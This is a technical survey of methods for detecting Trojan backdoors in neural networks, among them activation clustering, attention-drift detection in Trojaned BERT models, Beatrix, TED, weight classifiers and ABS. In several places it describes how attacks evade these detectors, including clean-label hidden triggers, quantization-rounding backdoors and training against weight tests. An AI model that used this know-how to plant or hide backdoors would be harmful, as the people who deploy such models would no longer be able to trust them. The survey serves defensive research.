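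*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

Both 2018 methods need the poisoned training set, so someone who buys a finished network can't use them. This requirement also helps explain their poor results in the MDTD tests, which used them to check individual inputs.

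### Shortcuts between shallow and deep layers

A buyer can instead examine which of the network's units activate together. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) run many inputs through a network and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the activations of every pair of units, including units in different layers. They define the distance between two units as $1-\rho$, so units that activate together are close.

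They then raise a distance threshold step by step and connect every pair of units whose distance is below it. Separate groups of units merge, and closed loops appear. Three units that are all connected to each other form a filled triangle, and a loop disappears once triangles fill it. For example, suppose four units form a ring, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between opposite units. The loop appears at a distance of 0.4, when the neighbours connect, and disappears at 0.7, when the opposite units connect. Its persistence is the difference, 0.3.

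Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 Trojaned digit-recognition networks. In the Trojaned networks, groups of units merged at smaller distances on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. That loop often contained a link between a shallow layer, near the input, and a deep layer, near the output. Such links hardly ever appeared in clean networks. They probably form because shallow units can recognise a small, local trigger, and the final answer depends heavily on those few units.

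That comparison used triggered images, which a buyer may not have. Zheng and colleagues therefore also estimate the correlations from a few clean images, altered one pixel or small patch at a time. They summarise the groups and loops in 12 numbers and train a small classifier on them. This training requires labelled reference models.

The detector's ROC-AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on four sets of networks that the team had built. On one of these sets, a classifier that used the correlations directly reached 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the topological one, so the loops and groups add information. The detector did worse on public networks from TrojAI's first round, scoring 0.87 on ResNets and 0.69 on DenseNets. DenseNets contain direct connections from early to later layers, so clean ones may have shortcuts similar to those in Trojaned networks. That can't fully explain the low score, because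 the detector reached 0.93 on the team's own DenseNets.

### Attention drawn to trigger words

In transformers, which process most text today, some internal values are easier to interpret. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the text, and each weight determines how much information the token takes from that source. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied heads in which many tokens give their largest weight to the same token. They worked with BERT, a family of language models that developers fine-tune for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

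Such a head might focus on "brilliant" in the review "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren". Inserting the trigger word "entirely" into a Trojaned network's input moves the focus to "entirely", although that word does not describe the film. Lyu and colleagues call this attention focus drifting. The table gives the share of Trojaned networks, then of clean ones, in which at least one head showed this drifting.

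| What the head normally focuses on | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with strong sentiment | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
| Punctuation and separator tokens | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
| Other words | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

Each of the four columns covers one collection of reviews. Heads that normally focus on punctuation or separators distinguish the networks best, perhaps because an ordinary word rarely draws attention away from those tokens.

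The detector, AttenTD, must first find candidate triggers. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 clean reviews and keeps the words that change the network's answer on at least 90% of the reviews. It also combines the five most effective words into phrases. If an attention head focuses on any candidate, AttenTD flags the network. It therefore uses attention to check candidates found from inputs and outputs.

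On 1,375 networks, about half of them Trojaned, AttenTD was 94% to 97% accurate, depending on the reviews, while the best other method reached 73%. But the word and phrase triggers were also neutral words, apparently from the same lexicon as the detector's list. AttenTD can only check the attention paid to words it tries, so it could miss a trigger such as a rare name or an invented word, which might not be on the list.

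Attention drift also explains only part of the Trojan's effect. When Lyu and colleagues disabled all the drifting heads in the IMDB networks, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 31 percentage points. The triggers had worked about 97% of the time, so roughly two thirds of the triggered reviews must still have been misclassified. This result doesn't support their description of drifting as the main cause of the misbehaviour.

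Evidence on newer models is limited. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the 2022 figures for AttenTD. DetectViT also uses attention values, but it evaluates individual images rather than whole networks.

### When clean and triggered activations overlap

Clustering and spectral signatures assume that clean and triggered activations are separable, but training doesn't guarantee this. Training teaches the network to give triggered inputs the target label without requiring their activations to be separable from those of real members of the class.

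Chen and colleagues expected attackers to have difficulty exploiting this, because someone who only supplies data can't control how the network is trained. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack that needs only poisoned data. The poisoned images look like normal members of the target class and don't show the trigger. Spectral signatures was tested on roughly 900 images, 100 of them poisoned. Even with the target class known, the method selected 135 images for removal, and for most pairs of source and target classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. The outlier scores were misleading because many clean images scored higher than the poisoned ones.

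Very small triggers can also leave little separation between clean and poisoned activations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues apparently got their worst result with this kind of trigger, a grey pixel on images of aeroplanes labelled as birds, though they still removed most of the poisoned images.

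*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers that exploit natural vulnerabilities in networks nobody had poisoned. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher, so a low score doesn't rule out a working trigger.

An attacker who controls training can also penalise the network for any difference between clean and triggered activations. Tajalli and colleagues measured larger traces of such attacks in inputs and parameters, so a detector limited to activations would be at a disadvantage against them.

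### Beatrix: comparing correlations instead of averages

Dynamic triggers vary from one input to the next. The attacker trains a second network to generate a trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image usually fails on another. This variation undermines STRIP and the search for one universal trigger. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that dynamic triggers also make differences in average activations less informative. About 60% of the activation features tested in the paper didn't follow the normal distribution that some earlier detectors assume.

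Their detector, Beatrix, looks at how the channels of one layer vary together. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same feature at different positions in an image. If $v$ has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

$$G = vv^{T}$$

Each off-diagonal entry multiplies the values of two channels at every position and adds up the products. Suppose a clean image produces the values (1, 3) in both channels of a layer, while a triggered image produces (1, 3) in one and (3, 1) in the other. All four averages are 2, but the off-diagonal entry is $1\cdot1+3\cdot3=10$ for the clean image and $1\cdot3+3\cdot1=6$ for the triggered one. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from powers of $v$, which give more weight to strong activations.

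For each class and matrix entry, Beatrix computes the median value over clean images and the median distance from that value. It allows values within ten times that distance of the median. An input's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside this range, and the user sets the threshold from the scores of clean images.

Beatrix reached an $F_1$-score of 91.1% against dynamic triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. Most tests used 30 clean images per class, but on the tested networks it could still identify the target class with only eight per class, or when five of the 30 were poisoned. The buyer of a network could therefore use Beatrix without the training set, provided they can read the network's activations while it runs.

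### TED: following an input through the layers

Beatrix still works only if triggered inputs look unusual at the layer it examines. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that no single distance measure separates clean from triggered inputs in every network. To demonstrate this, they designed an attack whose triggers vary between inputs and work only on chosen source classes, which obscures the difference between clean and triggered inputs.

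The detector TED follows an input through the layers. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean examples by how close their activations are to the input's, and records the rank of the closest example from the class the network finally predicts. A real speed-limit sign might have the ranks 2, 1, 1 and 1 at four successive layers, because other speed-limit signs are close to it throughout. A stop sign with a trigger sticker, which the network misclassifies as a speed-limit sign, might have 60, 45, 12 and 1, because its activations stay close to those of other stop signs until the last layers. An outlier detector trained on the rank lists of clean inputs flags unusual lists.

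Ranks depend only on the order of the distances, so a layer with large activations doesn't dominate the result. An attacker who makes the last layer look normal also hasn't hidden the sequence of activations the input produced in earlier layers.

The ranks become coarse when clean data are scarce. With two examples for each of ten classes, there are only 20 examples to sort, and the worst possible rank is 19. *TED++* addresses this by defining a tube-shaped region around each class's clean activations and ranking inputs relative to its boundary. An input that leaves the tube can then stand out even with few clean examples nearby.

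Attackers can also adapt to TED by distorting the patterns it relies on, according to *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a version meant to withstand this. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents an attack that plants Trojans by controlling how a network's weights are rounded during compression, and reports that TED performed poorly in most of its tests.

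## Evidence from weights

Clustering, Beatrix and TED have to run the network to collect its activations, while weight analysis only reads the file that stores the network. If training on stickered stop signs changes a traffic-sign network's weights in a characteristic way, a detector can look for that change without any photographs. The same detector can work on networks for text, malware or games, because their weights are also lists of numbers.

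Detecting a Trojan from a network's weights is difficult because nobody knows in advance how it changes them. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether Trojaned networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They used image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. For each tensor (an array of weights, such as those of a single layer), they calculated the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and Trojaned networks overlapped so much that a threshold on them was no better than guessing. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier study that also found no significant difference between the weight distributions of clean and attacked networks.

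However, when Huster and colleagues gave a classifier the norm of each tensor separately, it was 64% accurate on held-out networks. The weights evidently contain some information about the Trojan, but it is spread over many numbers. Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why these norms help. Most weight detectors therefore learn the pattern from reference models.

### Linear weight classification

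Huster and colleagues' own detector treats every weight as a feature and looks for a flat boundary between clean and Trojaned networks. It needs a separate classifier for each network design. The steps are:

1. **Choose tensors.** The detector trains a small classifier on each tensor alone, tests it on reference models left out of the training, and keeps the 25 tensors that work best. Otherwise a word table with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with 64.
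2. **Normalise.** It divides the values in each tensor by their standard deviation.
3. **Subtract the original.** If all the networks began as copies of one public network, it subtracts that network's weights, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
4. **Sort.** For networks trained from scratch, it arranges the values in each tensor from smallest to largest.
5. **Fit the classifier.** It ranks the values by how well each one separates the two groups alone, keeps the best 1,000 and fits a logistic regression to them.

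The last step gives the probability that the network is Trojaned:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the list of 1,000 values, and training sets the coefficients $w$ and the offset $b$. Raising any one of these values either always increases $p$ or always decreases it, so the detector keeps values that separate the groups in a consistent direction.

Subtracting the original network's weights probably works best before normalisation, although Huster and colleagues describe the steps in the opposite order. If the subtraction comes second, it shifts every network by the same amount, and a linear classifier can shift its boundary to match. Normalising the differences instead removes the size of the change and keeps its direction. For example, if a tensor is (2, −1, 3) in the original and (2.1, −1.2, 3.1) in the suspect, the differences are (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and dividing them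 by their standard deviation gives about (0.7, −1.4, 0.7). A network fine-tuned twice as far in the same direction would produce the same three numbers. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering networks.

Choosing 1,000 values out of millions is risky when reference models are scarce. If ten million weights had nothing to do with the Trojan, more than a thousand of them would still reach an ROC-AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance in a set of 25 clean and 25 Trojaned reference models. That is enough to fill the list. Choosing tensors first reduces this risk, because the detector ranks tensors by their results on networks left out of the training.

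### Why the order of hidden units matters

Take a network with one input $x$ and a layer of two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,3x) + 5\max(0,\,-x)$$

The file stores the incoming weights as (3, −1) and the outgoing weights as (2, 5). Swapping the two units changes all four stored numbers, giving (−1, 3) and (5, 2), but leaves the function the same. Both versions return 12 for $x = 2$ and 10 for $x = -2$. A layer with 64 units has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them, so the tenth weight in one network has no particular relation to the tenth weight in another.

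Sorting each tensor removes the difference, because both versions become (−1, 3) and (2, 5). It also removes some differences in what networks compute. A network with incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weights (5, 2) returns 30 for $x = 2$ and 4 for $x = -2$, but its sorted tensors are the same as those of the first network. Sorting preserves only the distribution of values, such as how large the largest weights in a layer are.

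Fine-tuned networks rarely have this problem, because they inherit the order of their units from the original network and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little for units to exchange roles. The table shows ROC-AUCs with and without sorting. The first four rows are for networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, with 250 labelled networks per task, and the last three are for networks from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

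| Networks | Start of training | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | Public network | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | Public network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
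| TrojAI images, vision transformer | Public network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With sorting, the average over the four challenge tasks is 0.94, well above the organisers' best baseline (0.737) but below the winning entry (0.9998). However, Huster and colleagues tested on held-out labelled networks, because the labels of the official test set weren't public. The organisers deliberately made these Trojans hard to detect, so the result is impressive for such a simple classifier.

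Huster and colleagues write that sorting slightly degrades results on fine-tuned networks. Their leaderboard score for the September 2022 round is 0.99 with or without sorting, but the table shows losses of up to 0.20. On question-answering networks, the score dropped from 0.97 to 0.81.

Sorting isn't always necessary when networks start from random weights. The CIFAR-100 networks and one set of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning networks started this way, and both were perfectly separable without sorting. Some of the signal in these networks therefore can't depend on the order of the hidden units. It may lie in the last layer, where each row of weights belongs to a fixed class or action.

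### Weight statistics and learned features

Another way to deal with unit order is to use quantities that it doesn't affect. The largest incoming weight in the two-unit example is 3 before and after the swap. A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarised each layer, and sometimes each channel, by its minimum, maximum, mean, spread, norms and similar numbers. It also used singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The stable rank of a weight matrix $A$ combines them:

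$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

A layer with singular values 6, 6 and 5 has a stable rank of 2.7, while one with values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02 because a single direction dominates. A Trojan might create such a direction by linking the sticker strongly to one class. The team trained a random forest or a similar classifier on all the statistics, so it didn't have to decide which ones mattered.

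The SRI team wanted a network to learn the useful quantities itself, under the constraint that reordering units could not change its answer. Consider any function of three weights $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, written as a sum of constant, linear and squared terms. Without the constraint it has 13 coefficients. If the order must not matter, the three linear coefficients have to be equal, as do all the coefficients of squares and all those of products of different weights. That leaves four:

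$$a + b\,(x_1+x_2+x_3) + c\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2) + d\,(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

The incoming weights (3, −1) have a sum of 2 and a sum of squares of 10 in either order. For a whole weight matrix, the team's network uses similar sums over rows and columns. Unlike sorting, these sums can preserve information about which weights belong to the same unit.

The SRI team mostly gave its network histograms of weights and eigenvalues, because raw weights took up too much memory. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics processor with 24 GB. On small malware detectors from December 2022, where raw weights did fit, using them raised the ROC-AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. The learned features still did worse than ICSI's hand-picked statistics, which reached 0.99 in what appears to be the same round.

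### Results and reference models

The table compares the three methods on the rounds for which Huster and colleagues published leaderboard scores. The scores for the other two methods come from Reese and colleagues. All scores are ROC-AUCs. "Best rival" is the best other entry on the leaderboard when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Round | Labelled networks | Linear classification | Weight statistics | Order-invariant network | Best rival |
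|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022, object detection | 144 in 2 designs | 0.96 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Sep 2022, image classification | 288 in 3 designs | 0.99 | – | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Feb 2023, object detection | 121 in 3 designs | 0.52 | 0.75 | – | 0.93 |
| Jul 2023, reinforcement learning | 238 in 2 designs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Aug 2023, question answering | 120 in 3 designs | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | 0.99 |
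| Aug 2023, reinforcement learning | 222 in 2 designs | 0.89 | 0.95 | – | 1.00 |

Linear classification beat the best competing method in one round and tied with it in two. The competing methods were usually tailored to one round, while Huster and colleagues ran the same program on all of them, so the comparison understates how useful linear classification is. Its probabilities were less reliable. In the second reinforcement-learning round, it ranked most of the networks correctly, but its cross-entropy loss was 0.69, no better than assigning every network a probability of 0.5.

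The February 2023 round shows how much these methods depend on suitable reference models. Its test networks differed from the public ones in their triggers and in other ways, and linear classification did no better than guessing. Only one entry scored above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion. Linear classification can't have failed mainly because there were too few reference models, since the question-answering round offered about as many per design.

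A new trigger alone is probably not the reason either. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, and gave the Trojaned ones either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on networks with only one of these triggers still scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on networks with the other, if it sorted the weights. But the networks all had the same task and training procedure, which a buyer can't count on.

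Weight statistics did better in February 2023, perhaps because broad summaries change less between sets of networks than single weights do. But they also reached only 0.72 in one of the later malware rounds. Their main advantage is speed. Processing all the networks in a round took 9 to 50 minutes, except in February 2023, when computing eigenvalues for many large tensors brought the total to 34 hours.

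Huster and colleagues estimate that their method generally needs about 50 labelled networks per design. For the clothing networks, 20 were enough for an ROC-AUC above 0.95. The January 2022 round, which combined three text tasks with three designs, had only about 23 networks per combination, and many of the nine classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the published test networks to the reference set, every classifier reached at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77. The method is therefore of little use in the TrojAI rounds that supplied one clean and one Trojaned network.

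### A test on the last layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) proposed a test that needs no reference models. In many classifiers, the features entering the last layer can't be negative, and each class $c$ multiplies them by its own row of weights $W_{c,j}$. If a sticker has to make the network classify any image as a speed-limit sign, the "speed limit" row must produce a high score for a wide range of features. The row therefore tends to accumulate positive weights, which makes its sum $S_c = \sum_j W_{c,j}$ unusually large compared with those of other classes.

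Dixon's Q-test checks whether the largest sum is an outlier by dividing its distance from the second largest by the whole range:

$$Q = \frac{S_{\text{largest}} - S_{\text{second}}}{S_{\text{largest}} - S_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Suppose the sums for a ten-class network run from 1.0 to 2.0, except for one class at 5.0. Then $Q = (5 - 2)/(5 - 1) = 0.75$. For ten values from a normal distribution, a $Q$ above about 0.47 is suspicious at the usual 5% level. The test also identifies the attacker's target class, which a classifier trained on whole networks doesn't.

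Fields and colleagues tested over 700 networks with six types of trigger and five datasets, and report 100% detection on commonly used datasets. But the reasoning assumes a trigger that works on every image. A trigger that only affects stop signs doesn't require the target row to respond to such a wide range of features, so its trace in the weights is probably weaker. Two target classes can also hide each other. If a second class in the example had a sum of 4.8, $Q$ would fall to 0.05. The test is meaningless for a sentiment network with two classes, because $Q$ is always 1.

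Reese and colleagues add that last-layer weights naturally vary more in some designs and datasets than in others. A collection of labelled networks helps to set the threshold, so the test often needs reference models after all.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, from 2026, also examines only the last layer and needs no data, but it replaces the single sum with a set of indicators for each class. Some measure how concentrated a class's weights are and how much total weight the class has. Others include the bias, a constant the layer adds to the class's score for every input. A Trojan that leaves the row sums looking normal might still change one of these indicators.

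### Large networks and spare capacity

Weight analysis gets harder as networks grow, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the trigger activates $n$ units, each with an activation of 1, and the Trojan has to raise the target class's score by 10. If the work is shared equally, each unit's outgoing weight rises by $10/n$. With ten units that is 1 per weight, which should be easy to see. With 10,000 units it is 0.001, far less than weights usually differ between two training runs. Adding up the changes doesn't fully make up for this, because their combined length is

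$$\sqrt{n\cdot\Big(\frac{10}{n}\Big)^2} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This falls from 3.2 to 0.1, while random variation along any one direction stays about the same. Trojans would therefore be harder to detect in the larger network even if the detector were told exactly which weights to combine.

The ICSI team also found that its detection accuracy fell as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues warn that size may not be the only cause. Larger networks yield more features, so the classifier needs more reference models, and a Trojan may be easier to detect in some designs than in others of similar size. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a similar result for language models, in which the ROC-AUC of a detector for adapters dropped from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

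Size may matter less than spare capacity, which is what remains after the network has learned its task. A network that needs nearly all its weights to classify signs has little room for a Trojan that doesn't disturb something else. The January 2022 results offer some support. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, linear classification worked better on two less complex designs than on RoBERTa, a larger one. Huster and colleagues suggest giving a network no more capacity than its task requires, so that poisoning is easier to notice. This advice is easy to follow when training a network, but doesn't much help someone who downloads a large one and adapts it.

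TrojAI's evaluators tried to measure capacity directly, though they had to run the networks to do so. They recorded which units in a layer had a positive output for each input, and called each combination of active and inactive units a state. A layer with eight units has 256 states, or 128 for each of two classes. The inefficiency of a layer for one class is

$$\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i + \log_2 128$$

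where $q_i$ is the share of the class's inputs that produce state $i$. It is 7 if all inputs produce the same state, 6 if they are split evenly between two, and 0 if they use all 128 equally. The evaluators expected a class that contains a Trojan to use more states and so to have a lower inefficiency.

The evaluators tested this on toy networks with six hidden layers of eight units that separate blue dots from orange ones. In one test, the Trojan was a set of mislabeled dots inside the blue region. The inefficiency for blue dropped by at least 0.454 in every layer, while that for orange rose by at least 0.702. When they made the Trojan 2.25 times larger, both differences grew by roughly the same factor. But retraining a network from new random weights changed its inefficiency by about 0.46 on average, so the smallest drop for blue was no larger than this noise. On a harder spiral pattern,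 the differences were only around 0.03.

The evaluators also examined four large traffic-sign networks from the February 2021 round, one clean and three Trojaned. They calculated that a single layer could in theory encode more than two trillion classes, though each network had only 17. Certain levels of use appeared in all three Trojaned networks and not in the clean one, but with only one clean network this could be a coincidence. Images with a colour-filter trigger used some early layers less than clean images did, because the filter reduced the variety of colours. A Trojan therefore doesn't increase the use of every part of a network. Neither study tested whether spare capacity makes a Trojan harder to find in the weights, so that claim still rests mainly on the detection results and the arithmetic.

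### What a high score means

A high score from a trained weight classifier means that the suspect resembles the Trojaned reference models more than the clean ones, but something other than a Trojan may cause the resemblance. For example, if the evaluators trained the Trojaned reference models for longer than the clean ones, the classifier could learn to recognise long training. Reese and colleagues also warn that compression can change weights in ways that imitate or hide a Trojan. This matters for downloaded networks because people often compress networks before sharing them.

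The score doesn't reveal the trigger either. Someone who gets a 0.9 probability that a traffic-sign network is Trojaned still doesn't know whether to test it with yellow squares, flower stickers or sepia filters, and has nothing to show a supplier who denies tampering.

This limitation applies to classifiers trained on labelled networks, but not to all evidence from weights. For small language models, Khilar compared a suspect model's weights with those of the public original and a few clean fine-tuned copies. Without running the suspect model, Khilar correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. An attacker who trained against this test defeated it without weakening the Trojan. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can find.

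## Detectors that join two kinds of evidence in one method

Weight scores don't reveal the trigger, and a reconstructed trigger may only exploit a natural feature, so some detectors use one kind of evidence to make up for the weakness of another. They change or search one part of the network, such as a hidden unit, and measure the effect somewhere else, such as the output. AttenTD, a simple example, uses a network's outputs to find candidate trigger words, then checks those words using the network's attention values.

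### A toy network with two hidden units

Suppose a network receives five pixels of a sign, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and has two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2+x_3-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_4+x_5-1.5)$$

$$S = h_1 + 10\,h_2 - 1.5$$

The network outputs "speed limit" if $S$ is positive and "stop" otherwise. The first unit responds to the shape of a speed-limit sign and the second to a sticker over the last two pixels. A clean stop sign with the pixels (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) gives $h_1=0.2$, $h_2=0$ and $S=-1.3$. The sticker raises the last two pixels to 1, so $h_2=0.5$ and $S=3.7$.

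A search that starts from the clean image and follows the slope of the output can't find the sticker. The second unit is off, and a small change to either of its pixels leaves it off, so $S$ doesn't change. Brightening the first three pixels does raise $S$, so the search brightens them until $S$ turns positive, after a total change of 1.3. This paints a speed-limit sign over the stop sign, which would fool a clean network too. Because of the Trojan, a total change of only 0.63 would also make $S$ positive, but the search never finds it.

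Access to the hidden units solves this. Raising the first unit to its maximum of 2 increases $S$ by 1.8, while raising the second to its maximum of 0.5 increases $S$ by 5. The second unit is clearly more suspicious, so the search can target it instead of the output. The search then increases $x_4+x_5-1.5$, the unit's value before the cut-off at zero, which depends on only two of the five pixels. Both go to 1, which reproduces the sticker. Pasted onto any other stop sign, the sticker gives an $S$ of at least 3.5.

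Real searches use many images and random starting patterns, so they don't always get stuck like this. But Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe a similar failure in *ABS*. They trained a network to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. Neural Cleanse, which searches from the output, found a pattern close to the rectangle about 60% of the time, and otherwise found something that looked like a wing.

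### Artificial Brain Stimulation

Liu and colleagues' detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), applies the toy procedure to whole networks. It needs the network and at least one clean image per class:

1. Run a clean image through the network. Hold all units in a layer at their observed values except one, vary that one and record the score of every class.
2. Find the units that lift one class far more than any other, on every image. Keep the top ten.
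3. For each of these, search for an image change that raises the unit, leaves the rest of its layer alone and stays small.
4. Apply the change to clean images that the search didn't use, and measure how many of them move to the target class.

For the second step, let $Z_c(x,a)$ be the score of class $c$ on image $x$ when the unit has the value $a$, and $Z_c(x)$ the score without interference. The unit's lift for class $c$ is

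$$r_c=\min_{x}\Big[\max_a Z_c(x,a)-Z_c(x)\Big]$$

and ABS ranks units by the gap between their largest and second-largest lift. The minimum removes units that work on only some images. The gap removes units for natural features that several classes share. The third step is a further filter, because units for natural features usually respond to the same parts of an image as other units, so no image change can raise one of them alone.

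The 2019 tests covered 177 Trojaned and 144 clean image networks. In the Trojaned networks that the team trained, the reconstructed triggers moved 90% to 100% of images to the target class, depending on the attack and the network design. The highest rate in a clean network ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the task and design. The 80% came from CIFAR-10 networks in which the "trigger" resembled a deer's antlers. Most deer in that dataset have antlers, so the networks had learned antlers as a strong natural feature that can also make them classify other animals as deer.

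Liu and colleagues also scanned the three stickered-sign networks from BadNets. The reconstructed triggers worked on 97% of images for the yellow square, 98% for the flower and 77% for the bomb, compared with 5% for a clean network. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code flags a network when this rate exceeds 88%. At that threshold, the code would not flag the bomb network.

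The ABS paper's comparison with Neural Cleanse is misleading. The "detection accuracy" it lists for ABS is the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers, while the figure for Neural Cleanse is the share of networks in which it found the target class. A network whose reconstructed trigger works on 90% of images therefore counts as 90% in the ABS average, even if ABS detects the Trojan with certainty. The running times are easier to compare. On a 110-layer traffic-sign network, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours, mainly because ABS uses the suspicious units to choose which classes to search.

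The team also scanned 30 networks from a public download site. For one age-estimating network, the reconstructed pattern caused 88.1% of 1,000 test images to be classified as 25 to 32 years old. The next-highest rate among the 15 age networks was 57%. Liu and colleagues call the network suspicious "or at least faulty", but they couldn't tell which without its training data.

ABS depends on one unit being enough to activate the Trojan. This held in the 2019 tests, where each network had between two and eight such units on average. Liu and colleagues then trained networks to spread the Trojan over more units. ABS still detected these networks, but it had to search for triggers for 40 units instead of ten. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a Trojaned network that easily evades ABS in a simpler way. Its trigger works only when a yellow triangle and a red square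 appear together, so raising any single unit's activation may do nothing.

### Checking a reconstructed trigger against natural differences

The antler example shows that a successful trigger does not prove that a network has a Trojan. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* counted the false alarms of existing scanners in 2022 and proposed a remedy called Ex-Ray. Ex-Ray starts with a reconstructed trigger and then examines activations, whereas ABS does the reverse.

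Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network classify frogs as deer. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of units that separates the two classes. Copying these units' activations from deer images to frog images must make the network classify the frogs as deer, and copying them from frogs to deer must have the reverse effect. Ex-Ray then finds the units that separate plain frogs from frogs with the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray dismisses the pattern because it only imitates the features of a deer. A real trigger, such as a yellow rectangle, should change other units.

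Reese and colleagues report that this check improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. These gains measure what activations add to a finished input search. But the check could rule out a real Trojan if the attacker builds the trigger from natural features, such as parts of a car and a frog in the same image.

### Attributions as features for a classifier

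ABS changes every unit to see what it does. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each pixel or unit contributed to a class's score. In a linear last layer, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, examined which units contribute to a class that the network did not choose. For each class, their detector, TrinityAI, runs clean images through the network and ranks the units in the second-to-last layer by their average contribution to that class. It then sets the highest-ranked units to twice the layer's largest activation, a few at a time, and records how the network's accuracy falls. In a Trojaned network, accuracy should collapse after only a few units are changed, because these are enough to simulate the trigger. A small network trained on labelled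 reference models converts the accuracy curves for all classes into one Trojan score.

The ranking relies on trigger units being slightly active on clean images. In the toy network, the sticker unit is off for a clean stop sign, so its contribution is $10\times 0=0$, less than the shape unit's 0.2, and TrinityAI would rank the wrong unit first. If the sticker unit's activation were 0.05, its contribution would be 0.5 and it would correctly rank above the shape unit. Sikka and colleagues found evidence of such activity in their networks, where some units responded both to the trigger and to ordinary parts of an image.

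On the public networks from TrojAI's first three rounds, the main version of TrinityAI had ROC-AUCs of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72. It scored higher in every round than Neural Cleanse, which doesn't learn from labelled networks. TopoTrigger, which learns from labelled networks and uses an improved input search, later scored higher than TrinityAI in all three rounds, so looking inside the network doesn't guarantee a better detector.

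The breakdown for the second round, measured with a slightly weaker version of TrinityAI, shows where it fails:

| Trojaned networks in the test | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on all classes | 0.95 |
| Trigger works on two source classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on one source class | 0.55 |
| At least 29% of training data poisoned | 0.78 |
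| Less than 29% poisoned | 0.62 |

With one source class, the standard deviation over repeated tests was 0.06, so the result was indistinguishable from guessing. Sikka and colleagues explain that the shortcut to the target class becomes easier to see as more classes use it.

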